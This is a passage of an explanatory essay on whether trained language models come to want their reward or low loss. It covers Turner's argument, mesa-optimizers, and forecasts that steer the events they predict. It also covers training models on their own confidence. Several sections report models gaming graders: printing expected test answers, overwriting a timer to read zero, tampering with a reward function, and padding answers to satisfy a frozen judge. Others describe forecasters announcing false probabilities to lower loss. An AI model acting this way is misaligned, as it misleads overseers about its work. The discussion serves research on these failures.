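SMiRL rewards low surprise and curiosity rewards high surprise, but researchers call both intrinsic. This fits the engineering definitions. For Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, a reward is intrinsic if it depends on the agent's policy or on the probabilities of what happens next, so that it can change as the agent learns. Multiplying such a reward by −1 does not change what it depends on. The term "intrinsic" therefore describes how a program calculates the reward and does not indicate what the reward favours.

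The definitions also lead to different classifications of similar cases. Aubret and colleagues classify hunger as internal but extrinsic, since it arises inside the body but concerns something outside it. Kiefer counts an active inference agent's built-in preference for a healthy body as intrinsic. Behaviour alone may not show whether a motivation is intrinsic. In another of Aubret and colleagues' examples, one student does his mathematics homework because it interests him, and a classmate does it for the grade.

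Food is a poor test of motive for a similar reason, since an agent might seek it to stay within familiar states, to keep its options open or to continue moving. Other choices distinguish the objectives better. The table shows the reward per step, in bits, under each objective for an agent that already understands the devices but doesn't know the new coin's bias.

| Reward for | Watching a known fair coin | Watching a new coin | Pressing 16 buttons that do nothing | Pressing 16 buttons that each show a different picture |
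|---|---|---|---|---|
| low surprise | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0, if it always presses the same one |
| prediction error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| information about the coin's bias | about 0 | 0.279 | 0 | 0 |
| empowerment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| maximum occupancy, actions only | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the devices had played no part in an agent's training, choices that followed one row would be some evidence of a motive. They would not yet be evidence of an intrinsic motive in the philosopher's sense, because the agent might collect new coins after finding that knowledge usually leads to food. To rule that out, one would have to see whether it still collected them when it had all the food it could ever need.

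## Language models trained to lower prediction loss

Ring and Orseau specified each agent's objective in its definition, so there was no doubt about what the agent was after. A language model is harder to interpret because its builders train it to lower log loss on an enormous amount of text, which produces a network whose inner workings nobody wrote. Some of these models may want to predict the next word, as people often say they do, but that doesn't follow from how the training works.

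### One training step

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training normally penalizes the model using log loss.

Suppose the training text is "the cat sat on the mat", and a toy model that can predict only three tokens is given the text up to and including the second "the". The network produces a score for each of the three tokens, and the program exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. The model gives "mat" a probability of 0.25, so its loss on that token is 2 bits.

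| Token | Probability before | Change in raw score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.515 |
| sofa | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.295 |
| moon | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.190 |

The slope of the loss determines the changes. The score of the true token goes up in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other score goes down in proportion to its own probability. After this step, the loss on the same token would be 0.957 bits. A real step is far smaller and changes the scores indirectly. The training program moves each of the network's weights slightly in the direction that would lower the loss.

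The training program calculates the 2-bit loss by comparing the network's output with the text. The network receives only the text so far, not the loss. The training step would work the same way if nothing in the network represented the loss, as it did for the program that stored a single probability of heads. When someone uses the finished model to write a letter, there is usually no correct next token, so there is no loss to calculate.

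A large network might still represent something close to its loss. The entropy of the toy model's first forecast is 1.5 bits, which is its expected loss if its probabilities are right. Keeping track of this uncertainty could be useful to a network, but doing so would not by itself mean that the network wants to reduce it.

### Turner's argument about reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner made the general case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, and these are mostly about things other than reward.

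Turner gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste of the pizza releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to eating it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry", the reward would have strengthened that thought instead, and the person would have become a little more interested in reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen and thinks some people do care about reward for its own sake, but he denies that it is the usual result.

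He then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot eventually works out what the button does. It could seize the button and press it, but this would train it to press buttons, and it would stop putting trash away. If it cares about trash by then, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object in the maze, then training also selects for agents that reach red objects. Similarly, evolution selected organisms for leaving descendants, but people rarely have that as their main aim. So an agent that was selected for X doesn't necessarily want X. This doesn't settle which of the things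 that accompany reward an agent will come to want, or rule out that it will want reward itself.

Some reinforcement learning theorems guarantee that a program will converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that they assume the program explores thoroughly enough to find every source of reward. A person who explored that thoroughly would eventually have to cross the world to take an extremely rewarding drug. People avoid the drug partly because they have never tried it. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner's argument mainly concerns methods that adjust a policy directly according to the reward it earns, and he exempts AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

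Turner thinks a similar lesson holds for loss, and he separates four meanings of the word. The first is the calculation that a computer physically carries out during training, such as the one that produced the 2 bits. The second is the mathematical function, −log q(x). The third treats a loss function as representing a goal, as when people hope to find a loss "aligned with" writing good novels. Turner would drop this use and ask instead how the designer wants the system to think and why this loss would make it think that way. The fourth describes an agent that cares about achieving low loss.

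The fourth use is ambiguous too. An agent might care about a number stored at a particular place in the computer's memory, in which case it should overwrite that number with zero. Or it might care about its predictions matching the tokens that follow. Overwriting the number would then achieve nothing, but the agent might want to replace the rest of the book with the letter "a". The two agents would have the same loss throughout ordinary training.

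The loss is still useful for predicting what a model will do. A network that has achieved low loss on a wide variety of text will probably achieve low loss on similar text it hasn't seen, so we can guess its next token by asking which token usually follows in such text. This prediction of the network's output is equally good whether or not the network has a motive.

### Goals that training leaves behind

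Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training can produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. They called such a system a mesa-optimizer. Its objective might match the training objective, or might only have coincided with it during training. For example, an agent trained in mazes with red exits might learn to seek red objects. If the exit is later painted blue, the agent may navigate competently to the wrong place. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility that a forecasting model may likewise pursue a different objective on new predictions, even if training set the right incentives.

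Like Turner, Hubinger and his colleagues distinguish what a system is trained on from what it wants. But they ask whether the learned objective matches the training objective. Turner thinks this comparison is confused, because a loss is a means of changing a network and doesn't have to express any goal that the network could match.

Others think a capable learner could well come to pursue the signal itself. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on a forum, reports that the writer Gwern argued, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some of these algorithms, including the one SMiRL used, train a network to estimate future reward and choose actions by its estimates, so a representation of reward affects the decision much more directly. Another argument is that all the training tasks share the reward signal,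 while trash matters in one and rhyme in another. Turner noted in 2022 that broad training might strengthen reward-related thoughts across many tasks, but thoughts about trash or rhyme in only a few. He added that it also selects just as strongly for agents that simply do what is rewarded.

On all three positions, training favours systems with low loss or high reward. The positions differ on what a learner's decisions refer to when training strengthens them. If the learner is thinking about trash, it will probably end up caring about trash. If it already has the concept of reward and sometimes acts on it, training can turn that into a motive. Which of these happens depends on the learner's history and can't be determined from the loss formula.

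Turner's first version of the argument relied on the claim that an agent would encounter trash long before it understood reward, as children come to love their friends before they learn any neuroscience. He withdrew this claim for language models in a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, where he writes that a model that has read the internet knows about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. It may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and apply it to itself. He therefore considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

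Ordinary next-token training gives less basis for the dispute, because the network's only action is its forecast and the text has already been written. Suppose one network gives "sofa" a probability of 0.5 because it wants low loss and has worked out that 0.5 is best, while another just gives "sofa" 0.5. Their losses are identical. Training on the loss can favour the first network over the second only if their forecasts differ somewhere. Wanting low loss would matter more in a forecaster that could affect what happened next.

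### Forecasts that move the event

A penalty, or "scoring rule", is proper if a forecaster with no influence on the event minimizes its average penalty by announcing the probabilities it believes. Log loss and squared error are both proper. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that made the assumption of no influence explicit.

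Oesterheld and colleagues study what happens without this assumption. They were interested in "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions and might therefore be safer than AIs that act, although answers can also have effects. They call an honest forecast a fixed point, meaning that it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after the forecaster announces it.

For example, suppose a bank's chance of failing is 20% plus half the probability of failure that a newspaper's forecasting system announces. An announcement of 40% is a fixed point, since 20% plus half of 40% is 40%.

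| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance | Entropy of the outcome | KL divergence | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.811 | 0.133 | 0.944 |
| 18% | 29% | 0.869 | 0.052 | 0.921 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 |
| 60% | 50% | 1 | 0.029 | 1.029 |

Announcing about 18% gives the lowest expected loss, even though the announcement is false. Its inaccuracy adds 0.052 bits of loss, but it calms the depositors, which makes the outcome 0.102 bits more predictable.

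The penalty determines how far the best announcement is from the truth. Under squared error, the system should announce that the bank has no chance of failing. The bank would then fail 20% of the time, giving an average penalty of 0.2, compared with 0.24 for truthfully announcing 40%. Log loss prevents this extreme announcement only because the penalty is infinite when something happens that was forecast to have no chance.

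Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this kind of problem can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which a false announcement does worse than an honest one if the forecaster has no influence. For each such rule, they can construct a case where only one forecast is honest and it is not the best one to announce, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence, as the bank's depositors do. If the rule is smooth and the influence is drawn at random from a suitably well-behaved distribution, a best announcement that gives every outcome some chance is almost never honest. This is because an honest forecast can be the best one only if two slopes happen to cancel exactly.

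They also ran simulations with squared error and five possible outcomes. Of 1,000 randomly chosen influences, 948 produced a result within the time limit. On average, the best announcement was 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the honest announcement, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. The influences were simple and linear, so these figures are only a rough guide to how large such errors might be elsewhere.

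Chan (2022) had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that, for events with two outcomes, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. He also constructed a class of rules that avoids this within his model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with two outcomes and a limit on the forecast's influence, some rule can make the best announcement as accurate as the designer wants. But such rules must penalize errors much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. If the influence is as strong as in the bank example, and the designer wants an error of at most 0.01 by the same measure of distance, the rule in their proof penalizes a small mistake near a probability of two thirds about 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. An AI trained with this rule might learn to forecast well only where the penalties were large. With three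 or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength.

A forecaster can be accurate and still influence the outcome, because some events have more than one forecast that would be accurate once announced. In another bank example from the same paper, announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run makes that the real chance. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected log loss of 0.469 bits, so a forecaster restricted to accurate announcements would be indifferent between a safe bank and a probable run. If it is allowed to announce inaccurate forecasts, it gets its lowest expected loss, 0.364 bits, by announcing a chance of about 97%, which makes the real chance about 94%. The lowest expected loss it can get by forecasting a low chance of a run is 0.435 bits. The system would therefore help to ruin the bank only to lower its expected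 loss by 0.07 bits.

### Which training rewards steering

The proofs about scoring rules assume a forecaster that already has beliefs and chooses its announcement to get the best expected score. They don't show that training on log loss produces such a forecaster, and ordinary training often works against producing one.

In the first bank example, suppose the system starts by announcing 18%, and the trainer adjusts the forecast after each outcome, as in the step with "mat". At that forecast, the bank fails 29% of the time, so the adjustments raise the forecast on average, and they continue to do so until it reaches 40%. The expected loss rises from 0.921 to 0.971 bits because each adjustment treats the outcome as fixed and doesn't account for the forecast's effect on later outcomes.

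Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, attribute this to a "stop-gradient", which means treating part of a formula as a constant when calculating which way to adjust. Here that part is the probability of the outcome. Repeatedly refitting the forecast to the latest frequencies has the same effect, moving the forecast from 18% to 29%, then 34.5%, then 37.3%, and eventually to 40%.

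Other methods reward the system for steering the outcome. If the trainer has the system try random announcements and reinforces those that score well, announcements near 18% will score best. The table gives the result for the first bank under several methods that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss.

| Training method | Announcement it favours |
|---|---|
| adjust the forecast after each outcome, taking the outcome as given | 40% |
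| refit repeatedly to the latest frequencies | 40% |
| try random announcements and reinforce those that score well | 18% |
| estimate the average score of each announcement and choose the best | 18% |
| compare whole learning programs by their total score and keep the best | programs that announce 18% |

The last method can reintroduce steering without anyone noticing. An engineer might use a method from the top of the table, which takes outcomes as given, but run it with many different settings and keep the version with the lowest total loss. This selection can favor versions that lower their loss by influencing outcomes.

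Oesterheld and colleagues describe two more arrangements that lead to honest forecasts. One compares the forecaster with an expert who has to predict the same outcomes, so the forecaster gains nothing by making them easier for everyone to predict. The other is a prediction market in which each trader is too small to move the result much. Earlier researchers working on oracles tried to remove the influence of predictions on outcomes altogether, for example by having the system predict a world in which nobody reads its answer.

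Honest forecasts can still have large effects. In the second bank example, a system that repeatedly refits its forecast will drift from 59% down to 10%, but from 61% up to 90%. The starting point determines whether the bank survives, though the system prefers neither result. Some events have no honest forecast. Suppose a school gives extra tuition to any pupil whose predicted chance of failing is above 60%, and the tuition cuts the real chance from 90% to 20%. A system that refits will swing between 90% and 20% forever. A system that chooses its forecast to minimise log loss will announce exactly 60%. The pupil then gets no tuition and has a 90% chance of failing, but the system's loss is 0.795 bits, compared with about 1.2 if it had announced slightly more.

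Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a prediction machine in this position. The LessWrong page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* lists it among discussions of prophecies that make themselves more or less likely. Suppose people often ask such a machine what they are going to do next. Its answers make their behavior slightly more regular, and the machine learns the new regularities, particularly those that people tend to follow when the machine predicts them. Over time, the people and the machine could settle into very predictable habits. Each of the machine's adjustments would only have brought its forecast closer to what had just happened, but an observer might conclude that it had been trying to make its users predictable.

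Next-token training on existing text does not reward steering, because the model's predictions cannot change the text. Suppose half of the documents continue with a fixed legal phrase and the other half with one of eight equally likely names. A preference for easy predictions might lead a model to give the phrase a 90% probability. Since the phrase would still follow only half the time, the loss on predicting whether the phrase or a name comes next would rise from 1 bit to 1.737 bits. If the trainer instead scored the model on text it had written itself, always writing the phrase would bring the total loss, including the loss on which name follows, to zero. Writing in the documents' proportions would give a total loss of 2.5 bits. Fine-tuning on a model's own confidence changes the incentives in roughly this way.

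A company might also train each new model on web pages that earlier models helped write, which resembles repeated refitting. This might make the web more uniform, but it wouldn't reward a model for planning that outcome unless the company also kept whichever line of models had the lowest loss over several generations.

### Evidence from models that cheat

Most of the evidence about whether models pursue their training signal comes from reinforcement learning, which companies use after next-token training to make models better at tasks such as programming. A grader scores what the model does, so the model can affect its own score. Models have often exploited the grader. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may write one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers.

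Engineers call this reward hacking, but Turner argues in his follow-up essay that the name covers two behaviours. Gaming the specification means finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as printing the expected answers. Optimising reward means trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to always return the highest possible number. He thinks the cheating seen in 2025 models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was almost entirely specification gaming. A model could cheat on tests because it wanted reward, because it wanted to pass the tests, or because training had strengthened a habit of special-casing tests.

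Turner relies most on *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a version of Claude by gradual steps towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He takes this to support his prediction that trained systems don't care to tamper with their reward.

The low rate of tampering is some evidence that the model did not want a high reward above everything else, since a model that did, and understood its opportunity, should have tampered much more often. But the rate could also be low because the model usually failed to notice the opportunity, or had learned from other training that tampering was wrong. The experiment also tested only for tampering. As Turner acknowledges, a model could choose all its ordinary actions because they bring reward and never touch the reward function, and researchers have no reliable way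 to test for that.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it wants reward for its own sake either. Turner lists several explanations for a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else. It has the intrinsic motive that Turner argued against only if it wants reward for its own sake.

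He has proposed a stricter test, in which experimenters would give a system a clear choice between raising its reward signal without completing the task and completing the task without raising the signal. The system would count as a reward optimiser if it chose the signal more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and did so by interfering with the signal rather than finding a loophole in the task. The behaviour would also have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. In a second version, the experimenters would check whether the behaviour still appears in a system that has never read about AI, or depends on stereotypes about AI in the training text. The results would be much better evidence about motive than a high score, because the test separates reward from the things that usually accompany it.

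Several commenters on the follow-up essay thought the truth lay between Turner's two categories. One said that OpenAI's o3, also a 2025 model, seemed to want to "solve the task", and sometimes did strange things to do so that training had never explicitly rewarded. Solving the task meant something closer to what the grader would accept than to what the user intended, and could include tampering with test code. The same commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could. If this is right, o3 acquired a goal close to its training objective, as Hubinger and his colleagues thought possible, without wanting the reward signal itself.

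Another comment concerned a model that had to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer so that it always reported zero. The commenter thought this looked more like hacking the reward than gaming a specification. Someone else replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera pointed at a robot, so the model had given the function a false reading without altering the function itself. The distinction is reasonable, though it depends on where the engineers drew the boundary of the reward function. The model might not represent that boundary at all, in which case we could infer little from its behaviour about which side of the boundary it cared about.

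A third commenter found it quite plausible that AIs would care about literal reward. The commenter argued that many people would try stimulating their own reward systems if they could do so reliably, and that people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a poor way to get lasting reward. Turner can agree that some people would stimulate their reward systems, because his argument requires only that most people's other attachments would hold them back. The two partly disagree about what people would choose if the drawbacks were removed.

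Some also doubted whether the question has practical consequences, since a finished model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. One answer was that models may keep learning while in use, so the signal may still be there. Another was that a developer who expects a model to want the signal itself should put more effort into protecting the grader from interference and less into checking whether the model has learned some other goal. Similarly, a language model that wanted low log loss would be harmless while it could only predict finished text, but would need monitoring once it could choose what it would have to predict.

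## Language models rewarded for confident answers

Next-token training penalizes a language model for giving low probability to text that somebody else wrote. In 2025, several research groups began training models to be confident about text the models write themselves, without comparing it with any correct answer. When a model forecasts its own output, the output is drawn from the forecast distribution, so the KL divergence is zero and the expected log loss equals the entropy. The model can lower this loss by becoming more certain of what it will write, without learning anything about the world.

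The stated purpose of rewarding confidence is to improve reasoning. Developers usually teach models to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, but answer keys are expensive, and nobody can write one for a problem that experts cannot solve. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so the researchers hoped that rewarding confidence would also reward correct answers.

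### Four measures of confidence

In most of these methods, the model writes several responses to the same question, and the training program gives each a reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable. A response has T tokens, and the model draws token t from the distribution p_t. The share of the responses that end in answer a is s(a), and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

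| Reward for | Formula for a response with answer a |
|---|---|
| low token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(p_t) |
| self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U, p_t) |
| low entropy over whole answers | s(a) |
| majority agreement | 1 if a is the most frequent answer, otherwise 0 |

Entropy over whole answers is −Σ s(a) log s(a), where s(a) is the share of responses that give answer a. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* lowers it by grouping responses by meaning and rewarding each response by its group's share. If a model writes "one half" and "0.5" equally often, it has 1 bit of entropy at that point in the text but none over answers, so only the token-level reward pushes it to settle on one wording.

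Self-certainty and low entropy both favour distributions that are far from uniform, but self-certainty reverses the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, which can change the ranking. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. One model gives two of them 49.9% each and the other two 0.1% each, while another gives one token 85% and the rest 5% each. The first model has more entropy (1.021 bits against 0.848) because it splits nearly all its probability evenly between two tokens, but it also has much more self-certainty (3.484 bits against 1.300) because it gives the other two tokens almost no probability.

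### Early results

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems using self-certainty as the only reward. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, while LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval test programming, which was not part of the training.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
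|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| majority agreement | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Zhao and colleagues say that training on self-certainty matched training on correct answers in mathematics, though its scores were two or three points lower. It did better on programming, perhaps because self-certainty scores the whole response and so encourages the model to write out more of its reasoning.

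Training seems to have helped the model use abilities it already had. After ten training steps, the self-certainty model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly higher than at the end of training. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. It presumably already knew most of the arithmetic, since the training problems came without answers.

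Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewarded only for low entropy did as well as or better than strong baselines that used 60,000 labelled examples. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that reducing entropy over whole answers raised another Qwen model's score on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%.

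Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) obtained the most extreme result, in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps to lower its token-level entropy on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 53.0% to 78.8%, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 29.2% to 51.1%, matching a model trained by reinforcement learning on 129,000 examples. The training did not use the dataset's answer to the sail problem, so it was unaffected by an error in that answer, which is given as 12.8 miles per hour but should be about 12.7.

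However, Gao and colleagues did need an answer key to choose the problem, because they picked problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. With identical settings, the average score could also differ by a factor of two depending on the random seed, so they repeated each experiment at least 16 times.

Low entropy may not fully explain gains like these. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang trained a small Qwen mathematics model on a single problem, using only the entropy term from an earlier single-problem experiment. That term pushed entropy up, and the model still improved from 39.8% to 63.8% on MATH500. If pushing entropy in either direction helps, some of the benefit probably comes from a side effect of brief training, such as learning to present answers in the expected format. But not all training helps, since Qwen2.5-3B performed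 much worse after Zhao and colleagues gave it random rewards.

### Two questions

Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 30% of the time. When it gets a question wrong, it always gives the same wrong answer to that question. The entropy over answers is 0.971 bits for the first question and 0.881 bits for the second, so the model is already more certain about the question it usually gets wrong. A reward for agreeing with the majority answer is also higher on that question, averaging 0.7 against 0.6 on the first.

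*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses how rewarding majority agreement changes such a model. Training normally includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the model's previous behaviour. The optimal trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the relative odds of all other responses unchanged. If β is about 1.44, each full round of optimisation doubles the majority answer's odds. In practice, each training step moves the model only part of the way to the optimum.

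| Rounds | Right on the first question | Right on the second question | Average accuracy | Average entropy over answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 45% | 0.926 bits |
| 1 | 75% | 17.6% | 46.3% | 0.742 bits |
| 2 | 85.7% | 9.7% | 47.7% | 0.525 bits |
| 5 | 98.0% | 1.3% | 49.6% | 0.123 bits |
| no limit | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

On both questions, the reward makes the favoured answer more probable, which is an improvement only if that answer is right. A reward for correct answers would have moved the probability of the correct answer towards 100% on both. The researchers wanted correct reasoning, but the formula measures confidence, and on the second question greater confidence makes the correct answer less probable.

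Average accuracy still rises, because the model gains 40 points on the first question and loses only 30 on the second. A benchmark that reported only the average would not show that the model now gets the second question wrong every time. If the test included another question like the second one, accuracy would fall from 40% to 33.3%. The final score is the share of questions on which the model gave the right answer most often before training. Taking the untrained model's most frequent answer to each question, over many tries, would give the same score.

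Sharpening also destroys useful variety. Eight answers to the second question drawn from the untrained model have a 94% chance of including at least one that is right. After five rounds, the chance is 10%. This matters when answers can be checked, for example by running a program, because a checker can pick out a rare correct answer only if the model still gives it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly criticizes majority voting for discarding every response outside the majority, however good. It adds that the right answer is not always the most frequent one, especially on complex reasoning tasks.

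He and colleagues prove that a model trained on majority agreement converges on its initial majority answer if each step raises that answer's probability and the majority never changes. The second condition requires many responses per vote. With only eight responses, the wrong answer to the first question would outnumber the right one in 17% of votes, and a few unlucky votes early on could reverse the outcome. With 64 responses, the number *TTRL* (2025) uses in its influential version of the method, the wrong answer would outnumber the right one in about 4% of votes.

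The same pattern appeared on real problems when He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, with a reward based on the average log-probability of its tokens. On 22 problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether its answer was correct. Its answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's default answer was not.

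### Rise and fall

When He and colleagues trained the same model for longer, on about 17,000 problems with majority agreement as the reward, it at first kept pace with a model trained on correct answers. Then its accuracy on competition problems fell while its reward continued to rise. The table of two questions suggests a different pattern, in which accuracy rises or falls steadily and then levels off. He and colleagues tried five rewards and varied the main settings of each, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps.

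Gao and colleagues saw the same thing over far fewer steps. Their model's average score peaked around the tenth step, then declined as its entropy continued to fall, a problem they call "over confidence".

The rewards fail in different ways that are easy to predict from their formulas. One of the five is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.9 for each token scores 0.349, while a two-token answer with only 0.6 for each scores 0.36. The model trained on this reward learned to give very short answers. Token-level entropy is an average, so a model can lower it by adding predictable text. If a 100-token response averages 0.5 bits per token and the model then repeats itself for another 100 tokens at 0.02 bits each, the average falls to 0.26 bits although the answer is the same. Models trained on the two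 entropy-based rewards filled their responses with repetition. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up repeating the same character whatever the prompt.

Majority agreement and self-certainty declined more slowly. Zhao and colleagues describe self-certainty as stable, but their comparison with entropy minimisation covered only two passes through 7,500 problems, which might have been too short to show a later decline.

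Surprisingly, more training data also made the model less stable. He and colleagues' model remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. They suggest that a model can become certain about a few problems through small, local changes, but that becoming certain about thousands changes its behaviour everywhere. As they expected, the model trained on 32 problems had moved less from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 0.057, about half that of the model trained on 512.

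They then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became certain of those wrong answers, yet its scores on two sets of competition problems improved. It can't have learned anything correct from the answers it was rewarded for. He and colleagues argue that training made the model favour its most likely answers in general, which helped on other problems where those answers were right.

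### Dependence on the starting model

If sharpening only brings out what a model already favours, how much it helps should depend on the model. Gao and colleagues applied their ten-step method to several other models, and the table gives the average scores over the same six benchmarks. Llama is a family of models from Meta, and SimpleRL-Zoo is a model that had already had reinforcement learning on correct answers.

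| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 49.3% | 44.5% |

The model with the lowest initial score improved the most. It specialised in mathematics and evidently had abilities that its initial score didn't reflect. Qwen models might have seen the benchmark problems during their original training, which would make their favoured answers right more often. A later version of the work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, addresses this possibility by training a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on carefully filtered text, and still reports substantial gains.

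He et al. use this dependence to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on correct answers. They count the steps of majority-agreement training a model goes through before its rewards almost never go to correct answers. Across seven models, those that lasted more steps also gained more from ordinary training. The test needs no answer key during training and used less than a fifth as much text as the full training it predicts. It works because it measures how often a model's confidence is justified, which the reward doesn't take into account.

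### How far it scales

Most of the 2026 work aims to prevent wrong majority answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop in the second question, where a popular false answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of each vote, and uses external tools to check answers before they count. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant each problem's leading answer is and how often that answer changes, to allow intervention before the correct answer disappears. *SelectTTRL* (October 2026) keeps the majority reward unchanged and selects which questions to train on.

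Only the tool checks add information about which answer is correct. The other two can avoid some of the damage, but when the model consistently prefers the wrong answer, the votes look the same as when it consistently prefers the right one.

He and colleagues conclude that rewards drawn from a model's own confidence cannot keep improving it indefinitely, and that rewarding answers that pass an outside check is more promising. Proof checkers and program tests remain reliable as models get stronger. In a smaller experiment, they had models verify their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, in which it is hard to find an expression that reaches a target number but easy to check one. The models improved more than they did with an entropy-based reward, and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B went from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base model appeared to exploit its own lenient checking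 for a while, but the rewards then became accurate again. This evidence is preliminary and comes from a puzzle chosen because checking is easy. Checking may be as hard as solving for many of the questions that motivated this research, such as those that experts can't answer.

### Becoming certain and wanting certainty

A model trained on these rewards becomes more certain, but this is poor evidence that it has a motive to be certain, because other methods have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues found that training on correct answers also raised self-certainty. Agarwal and colleagues describe a method that lowers entropy without training, by adjusting the model's scores for each token as it writes. The model's weights stay the same, so it would be odd to say that the adjustment gave it a new desire.

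In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to measure how certain each response was. After about 100 steps, the model being trained learned to raise its reward by adding a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This cheating might seem to be better evidence that the model would do anything for certainty.

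But training could have produced the habit without any such aim. If a few responses happened to include an extra problem and scored well, training would have made such responses more common. Zhao and colleagues report that, even before training, the larger Qwen2.5-7B went on to an unrelated problem after finishing the one it was given, and that their original training setup strengthened this tendency. The reward in the frozen-copy experiment also depended on the copy's certainty, so if the model wanted anything, it might have been a high score from that judge rather than certainty of its own. The trick did not appear when the judge was updated along with the model.

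A better test would give the trained model a difficult question and two options it had never met in training. It could look up the answer in a reliable reference work, or it could turn on a setting that makes it always write its most probable next token. The setting would remove all uncertainty about what the model writes without making its answers more reliable. A model that wanted to be right should look up the answer. One that wanted low entropy in its output should be indifferent between the two options, and should choose the setting if looking things up took any effort. A model that had become more certain without acquiring either preference should choose each option about as often as it did before training.

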